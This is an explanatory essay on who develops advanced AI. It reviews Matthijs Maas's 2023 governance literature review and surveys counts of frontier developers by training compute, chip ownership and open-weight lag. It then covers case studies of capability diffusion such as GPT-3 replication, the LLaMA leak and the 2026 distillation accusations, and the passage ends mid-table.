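# Who builds advanced AI: developers, the spread of capabilities and races in Matthijs Maas's 2023 review

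## What the review says about who builds advanced AI

Advanced AI governance is the study of how laws, institutions and norms can shape the most capable AI systems, both current and potential. By 2023 the field's literature was large and scattered, with few guides. In *Advanced AI governance* (2023), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), sorted that literature by the questions it helps to answer.

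The review has three parts. Part I covers work on the problem: how AI may develop, who will develop it, and the obstacles to governing it. Part II covers the options: the people and organisations with power over AI, the tools they have, and how others might influence them. Part III collects proposals, from licensing schemes to pauses in development. The review discusses who builds advanced AI mainly in Part I, but names the developers only in Part II.

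### Strategic parameters

Maas calls a feature of the world a "strategic parameter" if it largely determines what kind of problem AI governance faces. He sorts these parameters into three groups. Technical parameters concern how AI will advance and how hard it will be to make safe. Deployment parameters concern who is likely to develop advanced AI and how they are likely to develop and use it. Governance parameters concern when and how rules are likely to work.

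Two people who want the same outcome can favour opposite policies because they disagree about these parameters. If only a handful of companies can afford to train the best models, a government can license those companies or use its control of chip supplies to restrain them, and Maas lists both among the available tools. If a capability instead reaches thousands of groups within months of its first appearance, licensing the first few companies delays its spread only briefly, and preparing society for wide access may be the better use of effort. Maas's earlier *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance* (2022) set out to compare 15 positions in the field by their assumptions about such parameters.

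### The five deployment headings

Maas describes the deployment part as a map of the "game board", meaning the developers whose decisions may determine how advanced AI turns out. These include decisions about whether to deploy a particular system and how much to spend on alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend).

Maas begins with how many people work on AI, how much they produce, and where to find the projects that aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. For the size of the field, he cites one estimate, which Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made in January 2014. For AGI projects, he cites two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and for China, two reports from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank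 at Georgetown University.

The review next covers the inputs to AI development: computing power, chip factories, skilled people, data and software. Maas asks where they are, how their supply is changing, and which of them limits progress. The answer to this last question, which he calls "input criticality", directly affects who can compete. Owners of large data centres have the advantage if computing power is the scarce input, for example, while organisations without huge datasets can join in if developers learn to do more with less data. The sources are mostly measurements and policy studies, including CSET's work on semiconductors and immigration, and trend data from the research group Epoch, now Epoch AI.

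The third heading is the supply chain, which runs from the makers of chip-making equipment to companies that build products on someone else's model. The questions here are who controls the chokepoints (steps with so few suppliers that those suppliers, or their governments, can cut others off) and whether the same firms will both build AI and use it. Maas cites think-tank reports on chokepoints and relies partly on two informal papers, shared as Google Docs, for the future shape of the industry. In one, from 2022, Adam Salisbury argued that the main users of AI still made most of it in-house. He expected a later mixture, with AI firms selling access to some of their technology while keeping a large business in finished products. This is now the usual arrangement at the leading companies.

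The fourth heading, on the dispositions of developers, has a single entry, which covers how cautious the leading developers will be and how much they will invest in safety. Maas's example is the expectation that companies will "race forward" with only "naive safety effort". He cites two online essays from 2022, by Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Both are arguments, based on an imagined company, about what firms under pressure would do, and neither includes a record of what real firms had done.

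The last factor Maas lists is converging technologies, neighbouring fields whose progress might change who develops AI. He names cryptography and nanotechnology, citing one source for each, but does not explain how either would do so.

All of this takes up three pages, with twenty footnotes, in a report of more than 115 pages. The lessons from history take up about twenty pages. The deployment entries name a topic and cite works on it but rarely give a finding. These pages give references on how many organisations could train a leading model in 2023 and how likely the leaders were to stay ahead, but no estimate of either.

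### Open release, the spread of capabilities and races

Much of the relevant material is elsewhere in the review, and discussing it requires a few terms. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. The list of frontier developers grows as the cut-off for "near" is loosened. Maas discussed such problems of wording in a companion report of October 2023, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, where he noted that people often use "frontier AI" and similar labels interchangeably. He also cited a finding by Murdick and others that the definition of AI research affects which measures analysts use, and so which country they judge to be ahead.

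Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download, even if the developer keeps the code and training data private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner.

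Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others by any route, including published research, downloaded weights, employees who change jobs, and theft. Proliferation is the same process seen as a danger, because the capability reaches people who may misuse it or handle it carelessly.

Maas covers open release in several lists. His key actors include an "open" or diffusion-encouraging community, with Stability AI and EleutherAI as examples. He lists release practices for generative AI under existing industry norms, and norms for publishing research and sharing models among the tools available to companies and scientists. He puts the spread of technology under lessons from history, with cases ranging from nuclear espionage to stealth aircraft. He includes races under lessons from theory, along with critics of the phrase "arms race", and again under lessons from formal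 models.

Maas leaves the reader to connect these entries. Inputs and chokepoints help determine who reaches a capability first, and release decisions and the other routes of diffusion determine how long that developer has it alone. The expected length of that lead affects how companies behave. A company that expects rivals to match its model within months may feel less able to stop for safety tests than one that expects to lead for years. Competition can also affect diffusion, since a company that has fallen behind may publish its weights to weaken the leaders' hold on customers.

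Drawing on his 2020 dissertation, Maas lists a view of AI as a technology with low fixed costs and private-sector dominance, two features that make rapid proliferation likely. But one of his main sources on chips and cloud computing, Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua's *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), gives reasons to expect concentration. Belfield and Hua put the cost of an advanced chip factory at around $10 billion. They also reported that computing power in the largest training runs had doubled every six months from 2010 to 2021, and they expected the rising cost of training to put powerful systems beyond the reach of most academic groups and smaller companies. The two views are compatible if the first model with a given ability is expensive to build and later ones are cheap to copy. Whether the number of developers stays small depends on whether this is the case.

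The review comes closest to this issue in an entry under the supply chain, on whether the main operators of generative models or "copycat models" will dominate. The entry cites no source.

### The 2023 list of developers

Maas names developers in Part II, as "key actors", by which he means those whose decisions will strongly affect how advanced AI turns out. He groups them as follows:

- nine leading firms pursuing AGI: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Aleph Alpha, Adept, Cohere, Inflection, Keen and xAI;
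- seven Chinese institutions, followed by "etc.": the research arms of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and JD, the company Huawei, and two Beijing institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence;
- four large technology companies that might take a growing part: Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon;
- future laboratories not yet known, for which he borrows the name "Magma" from Cotra's essay.

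Maas took the first two groups from other sources. The nine firms come from an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay in which the investor Ian Hogarth argued for slowing AI development, and the Chinese names come from a July 2022 CSET report. Neither the list nor its footnotes give a test for inclusion, such as a score or an amount of computing power. The list includes organisations with a stated ambition or a research programme, and many of them were never frontier developers in the sense defined above.

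In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three were on the list, and Google appeared twice because it already owned DeepMind. xAI, now part of SpaceX, still trains large models. The other five firms have fallen behind or were never among the leaders. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, and Amazon hired Adept's founders a few months later. Aleph Alpha, a German company, shifted in 2024 from building large general models towards software for businesses and governments. Cohere sells models to businesses but doesn't compete for the top scores, and Keen, the small laboratory of the programmer John Carmack, has released nothing that competes with the leading models.

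The more serious omissions are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, three of the companies best known for open-weight models, the best of which now come from China. Zhipu existed when CSET published its report, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not. Of the seven developers Maas named, Alibaba is the most prominent for open-weight models, with its Qwen series. His placeholder for unknown laboratories was therefore sensible, though it did not indicate where new developers would appear or that they would release their weights.

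The group of large technology companies has held up best, more because of their infrastructure than their models. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest owners of AI computing power at the end of 2025 were Google, Microsoft, Meta (Facebook's parent company) and Amazon, the same four on Maas's list. But the company with the most chips doesn't necessarily have the best model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes that point in its title, and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share of computing power.

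### Limits, dated entries and later work

Maas estimated, without a count, that the review captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, "and likely less", partly because he mostly left out unpublished drafts in a field where much of the important work is unpublished. He called the review a snapshot that would soon be out of date. He also warned that including a work did not mean endorsing it, and that an entry without a source meant he had found little or nothing on the subject. The line on copycat models has no source, which by that rule means he found little or nothing on a subject that has since become central.

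Some entries were already old when the review was published. Besides the 2014 estimate of the field's size, Maas cites a sketch of the world's computing power from the same year, which he labels "very outdated".

A less visible problem is that Maas's market shares for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which developers train most large models, seem to describe personal computers. He gives Intel 62%, NVIDIA 20% and AMD 18%, with no date and no footnote on the entry itself. The same numbers appear in the Verfassungsblog article he cites for the whole hardware list, beside a chart from the market analysts Jon Peddie Research. They match that firm's figures for the third quarter of 2021, which PC Gamer's *Nvidia increased GPU shipments this quarter while AMD and Intel both down* (2021) reported. Dow (2021) explains in *GPU shipments increase year-over-year in Q3* that the count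 covers desktops, notebooks and workstations and includes integrated graphics, which are built into a computer's main processor. Intel led because it sells so many of those processors. Among separate graphics chips for PCs, NVIDIA had 83% in the same quarter.

The shares therefore don't show who supplied AI developers. Intel still led on the PC measure with 61% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Discrete GPUs See A 10.7% Yearly Increase*. Yet Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. A policymaker who used Maas's list to find the chip company with the most influence over AI would have started with the wrong company.

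Maas promised to try to update the review occasionally, but no new edition has appeared. In September 2026 the online version of *Advanced AI Governance* still listed the European Union's AI Act among regimes under development, two years after the Act came into force. The newest publications LawAI listed in May 2026 did not include a revision either. Maas remains a senior research fellow there, and LawAI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas* lists his subjects as the design of international institutions, the effect of AI on international law, and technology law that can adapt. Oxford University Press published his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* in 2025, and Leiden University announced an online seminar for February 2026 at which he would present it.

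## Counts and measurements of developers

The number of organisations that develop advanced AI depends on the definition. In 2020, researchers found 72 projects with AGI as their stated aim. By mid-2025, 12 developers had probably trained a publicly known model with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, but only two had one estimated to exceed 10^26. A third approach measures how many days a model is behind the best one available, so a developer can drop out of the leading group without any change to its model.

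### Organisations that aim at AGI

Two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted projects to develop artificial general intelligence. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, made the first attempt to list every active project and found 45 in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 in 37 countries.

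Most of the increase came from better searching. Both surveys drew on the field's journal and conference papers, web searches and what the researchers already knew. For 2020 the team added Crunchbase, a database of companies, GitHub, where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers of the first survey. After the wider search, they also revised the 2017 figure from 45 to 70, which means the field had grown by only two projects in three years, with 15 opening and 13 closing. The 2020 count of 72 is still a lower bound, because the team used only public information and searched mainly in English.

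About half of the projects were in private companies. Almost half were in the United States, and five were in China. More than half gave benefiting humanity as a goal, and the next most common goal was advancing knowledge. Few companies mentioned profit, though many planned to sell AGI as a product. Most projects had no public activity on safety, and some openly dismissed the concern. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly through basic research, and the team found no large government project.

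Most of these projects never came near the frontier. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two Swiss projects to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Many others were small companies, or university groups working on "cognitive architectures", which are hand-designed models of how the parts of a mind fit together. The current leaders got ahead by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and few organisations on the list could have paid for that. Fitzgerald and colleagues measured a project's size by its number of staff and did not record its computing power.

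Fitzgerald and colleagues' test also left out some organisations that did have the money. They put AI groups at several major technology companies in an appendix because they judged the work to be narrow AI. But a company with large data centres can adopt AGI as a goal more quickly and easily than a small group with that goal can get the data centres. They suggested that policymakers might do best to concentrate on the larger projects. That was good advice, although following it would have meant concentrating on the two brain simulations as well as on OpenAI and DeepMind.

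### Models above a compute threshold

Counting by resources avoids this problem. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act also uses this measure, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, and state laws in California and New York use 10^26.

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations. They came from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral, Inflection, NVIDIA, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and three Chinese companies, Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of the 33. DeepSeek was not on the list, though its R1 model was much closer to the frontier in January 2025 than any Aramco model. Evidently, a developer can use 10^25 operations without producing a leading model, and can come close to the leaders with fewer.

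Above 10^26, the list contains only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 figure is speculative, and Epoch AI's range for it extends down to 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI also gave no figure for eight models from OpenAI and Google. The true number of developers above 10^26 could therefore have been from one to four.

A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario and 80 in the high one) and more than 200 by 2030. The number of models close to the largest training run grows much more slowly. In a typical year since 2010, about three notable models have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the trend implies about 11 in 2030.

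For the mid-2025 list, the one-tenth rule sets a threshold of 4.6 × 10^25, which five developers meet: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. This rule is closer to what people usually mean by a frontier developer, because its threshold rises with the frontier.

All of these counts depend on estimates of uneven quality. The calculation is simple if a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or part of a word). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

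Many companies publish neither number. For some of their models, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, using a curve for each test fitted to models whose compute was known. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. His explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. A Chinese account of the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that outsiders had tended to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

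Working backwards from a model's score is likely to overestimate the operations used to train it. As algorithms improve, models need fewer operations to reach a given score, so a curve fitted to older models gives too high a number for newer ones. In Epoch AI's own checks, the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. But it also put Llama 3.1 405B too low, and Epoch AI did not use it for the newest models on the list, partly for this reason.

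Kaplan's statement doesn't show that the mid-2025 count was wrong, because it concerns later models and gives no figure for any individual model. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above 10^26. Nesov, who had published his own estimates for Anthropic's Opus models, then halved the number of chips he thought the company had used to train them.

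The statement is a bigger problem for 10^26 as a dividing line. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in any single training run. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it has called for a legal threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. Even so, if one of the three leading companies trains most of its models below 10^26, a count at that level will miss much of the frontier. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use so much of it. This suggests looking at all the computing power a developer has, not only at its largest training run.

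### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing power in "H100-equivalents", comparing each chip's peak speed with that of NVIDIA's H100. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes three quarters of Google's share to chips that Google designed. The figures for China leave out smuggled chips, so they are probably too low.

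Many of these chips serve someone other than their owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, while Google and Meta need part of their chips for search, advertising and outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Estimated use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
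|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These are the same five developers that the one-tenth rule picks out, but in a different order. xAI comes last here, although it had the largest known training run in mid-2025. One reason is that the table covers every use of the chips, including answering customers' requests, which took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

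The gap between first and last is less than threefold, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The order may also have changed since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

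### Distance from the best model

The most direct approach is to compare the models themselves. For open-weight models, analysts usually report a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones for major releases since May 2024. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the developer published the open model's weights.

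For example, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since.

If a closed model reached a score on day *c* and an open-weight model matched it on day *r*, the lag at release is *r* − *c*, the time the followers took to reach that level. On any later day *t*, the current lag is *t* − *c*, the age of the best freely downloadable capability. The current lag grows by a day each day and falls only when someone releases a better open-weight model. Both figures are accurate, so an advocate of open models can quote the lag at release while a critic quotes the current lag. The choice of measure also affects any count of developers. With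 a cut-off of 90 days, Moonshot would have counted as a frontier developer when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not by the end of November.

The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, released two days before. It scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading Chinese open-weight model was therefore about three months ahead of the leading American one, although the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, was American.

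The lag in Raschka's earlier figures did not narrow steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026. Ergo, the most recently released of the five, had the longest lag, at 175 days.

Other estimates of the lag are similar. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, put it at two to five months in its autumn 2026 report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months in September, using data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* notes that this is close to an Epoch AI estimate of four months. Mozilla campaigns for open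 models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but the agreement with Epoch AI makes the figure easier to trust.

The lag averages about four months but varies widely by subject. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. 凤凰网 also reports that on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the open models under 10%. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. That estimate is more useful than the average for a government planning for the threat from hackers.

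Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, object to the idea of one continuous lag between open and closed models. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time, and a benchmark stops being useful once most models do well on it. The article so divides the history of language models into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and uses different tests for each. In every era, one company makes an advance, and the others work out what it did and catch up. By this measure, open models have taken half as long in each new era as in the one before to match the closed model that began it.

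The objection is fair, but the result is weaker than it sounds. Three eras give only two halvings, and the dates depend on which model is chosen to start each era, which the article describes as subjective. The result also measures how long open models take to match the first model of an era, which is different from Raschka's lag. Open models can match the first reasoning model sooner than they matched the first chatbot and still be four months behind, if the closed developers have improved their models in the meantime.

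None of these methods can include models that nobody outside a company has used. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Kaplan's disclosure shows that Anthropic, at least, had. On Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI capability index, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. 机器之心 reports that an internal model from September scored 181.8 and another from November scored 186.3. The November model's lead over Fable 5.2 was larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model in November.

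The open-weight lag is longer than the public figures when measured from the first time anyone had a capability, and outsiders cannot work out how much longer. Open-weight developers may also have unreleased models, which would narrow the gap between the laboratories. The public lag is at best a rough guide for a government that wants to know who will reach a dangerous capability first.

### Whether the industry has become less integrated

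An industry is vertically integrated if the same companies control several stages of production, in this case chips, data centres, models and finished products. In the two informal papers that Maas cites, Salisbury and the AI researcher Sören Mindermann each forecast that AI would become less integrated, with more firms specialising in one stage and selling to firms at the next.

Developing models has largely become separate from owning data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the three leading developers using rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes xAI, before SpaceX bought it, as the only major independent developer that owned most of its computing power. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. The large cloud companies sell access to other developers' models as well as their own.

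Open-weight models have led to companies that specialize in running models they didn't train, a kind of business that barely existed in 2022. One such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put that at twice the volume OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March.

Google is the main exception. It designs its own chips, owns the data centres, trains Gemini and uses it in its search engine, and it has remained one of the three leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic may be moving the same way. Epoch AI reports that both are interested in owning computing power, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

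The forecast was right about the split between those who own computers and those who train models, but despite this specialisation, the five largest owners of computing power increased their share during the same period. The most successful independent developers therefore now depend on a few suppliers, some of which also compete with them.

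## Case studies of how capabilities spread

Open-weight developers can catch up with the closed leaders by rebuilding a model from the leaders' papers or by downloading released, leaked or stolen weights. They can also hire people who have done the work before, or train their own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Waiting helps too, because the cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling.

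### Publication and replication: GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in a May 2020 paper. It kept the weights private, so anyone who wanted their own copy had to train one. In the 2022 Rethink Priorities study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how GPT-3 and eight similar models came about.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Meta was the first group to deliberately replicate GPT-3, publishing OPT-175B about two years after the original. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried but failed. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests.

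The main obstacle was the cost of computing power. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including failed runs and experiments, the totals were $49 million and $6 million. Better chips accounted for much of the drop, and public software and know-how also made the job easier. Meta needed a core team of 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

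Expertise was the next largest obstacle, and money could partly replace it. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $10 million for computing needed around four people who had, between them, two years' full-time experience of training large models. A developer with only $2 million would have needed to spend it with almost no waste, using talent and hardware that only three to seven laboratories had.

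Google and DeepMind already had the money, chips and engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked only the knowledge that a model as large as GPT-3 would be so useful. He also ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor in speeding up its spread, so a company can prompt its rivals to pursue something just by showing that it is possible. He estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of larger models, nobody else would have made the discovery for another six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

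Running a model was much cheaper than building one. Someone with a copy of BLOOM, an open model of similar size, could generate 150 million words in a day for $240 in computing. Cottier therefore advised that governments and companies wanting to limit the spread should focus on model development. His figures are mostly rough estimates from nine models, and he left out leaks and espionage because they hadn't yet mattered.

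He also gave little attention to people who change employers. Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, so they already had experience that other newcomers had to acquire. Expertise also moved from a small company to a large one in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff.

### Leaked weights: LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the episode as evidence that a developer can't enforce limits on who uses downloadable weights.

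*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) had warned in the month of the launch that such a leak could happen, because researchers share files within their own circles. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering the model online.

Researchers at Stanford soon turned the smallest LLaMA model into a chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. They trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, combining Meta's weights with distillation from a competitor. In May a leaked Google memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" (a lasting advantage over rivals). Three years later both companies are still among the three leaders. Since a leak passes on only one version of a model, the developer can keep its lead by building the next one.

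### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, along with a paper on how it trained the model. This gave other developers both the model and the training method at once.

DeepSeek's costs attracted the most attention. The company had reported spending $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1, but that figure left out the research and experiments that came before the final training run. In Cottier's two cases, the full computing bill was about four times the cost of the final run. At a similar ratio, computing for V3 would have cost more than $20 million, excluding salaries, which was still cheap for a model so close to the frontier.

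The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI object to the figure for another reason. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls it misleading because it omits the cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly extracted from American models.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

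In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in China's state-owned Global Times. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026).

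In July the US government began making accusations too, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI said that distillation was the core of the strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

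The companies have said little. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered the Global Times in June, and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond in September. China's foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears". Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

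One Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, did reply to Kratsios. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news report, Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. But Raschka's measurements of the open-weight lag imply that Fable 5 was publicly available by 9 June, five weeks before K3's release. Anthropic temporarily withdrew its two most advanced models that month, which may explain the later date. Five weeks is too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it may be long enough to add a final stage of training on Fable's answers.

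The agencies' account also has a problem with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. DeepSeek may have used them for later models, but not for R1.

Anthropic can see its own traffic, so the evidence that the campaigns took place is stronger than the evidence of what they achieved. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the "billions of tokens" of distilled text that the agencies describe could not replace ordinary training data. They could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, where Alpaca needed only 52,000 examples. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported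 that researchers saw no evidence for the claim about K3, and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* adds that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation.

### Weapons programmes as precedents

Maas lists several technologies that spread more slowly than their critics feared. The bioweapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo all struggled to turn their work into effective weapons, even though some techniques were in the scientific literature. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't easily write down. The Soviet Union fits this account least well, since it produced anthrax in large quantities. China had limited success copying American stealth fighters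 between 1991 and 2018, despite having blueprints, former engineers and an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia.

These cases are a good guide to how developers learn to train a model, but not to how a trained model gets copied. A spy who steals an aircraft's blueprints still needs a factory that can build it, whereas stolen model weights are already the finished product, and every copy works as well as the original. The thief still lacks the skill to build the next version, which depends on many unwritten choices about data, software and failed experiments.

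Running a copy also takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 trillion bytes, the combined memory of 18 NVIDIA H100 chips, and running the model takes more. A small company can rent that many chips, but a person with an ordinary computer can't run the model. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the release of a model from access to it, which also depends on the user's resources and on how useful and easy to use the model is. A simple interface can help an unskilled criminal whether the weights are open or closed.

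Many states could have tried to build nuclear weapons and chose not to. Maas reports that 74 states decided to build or use nuclear reactors, and that analysts considered 69 of them potentially able to pursue weapons at some time. Ten states built weapons and seven abandoned their programmes. There is evidence that 14 to 23 states deliberately decided not to use their reactors to pursue weapons. Maas attributes this restraint to a mixture of norms, treaties, American pressure, export controls and domestic politics.

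This kind of restraint will be harder to achieve with AI, because companies can sell access to a capable model, while a bomb has no commercial use. Inspectors can also account for uranium more easily than for copies of a model file. The closest parallel to a nuclear programme is a very large data centre, which is expensive, visible and dependent on a few suppliers.

### The argument over open release

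Solaiman argues that "open or closed" is too simple a choice, and sets out six levels of access:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
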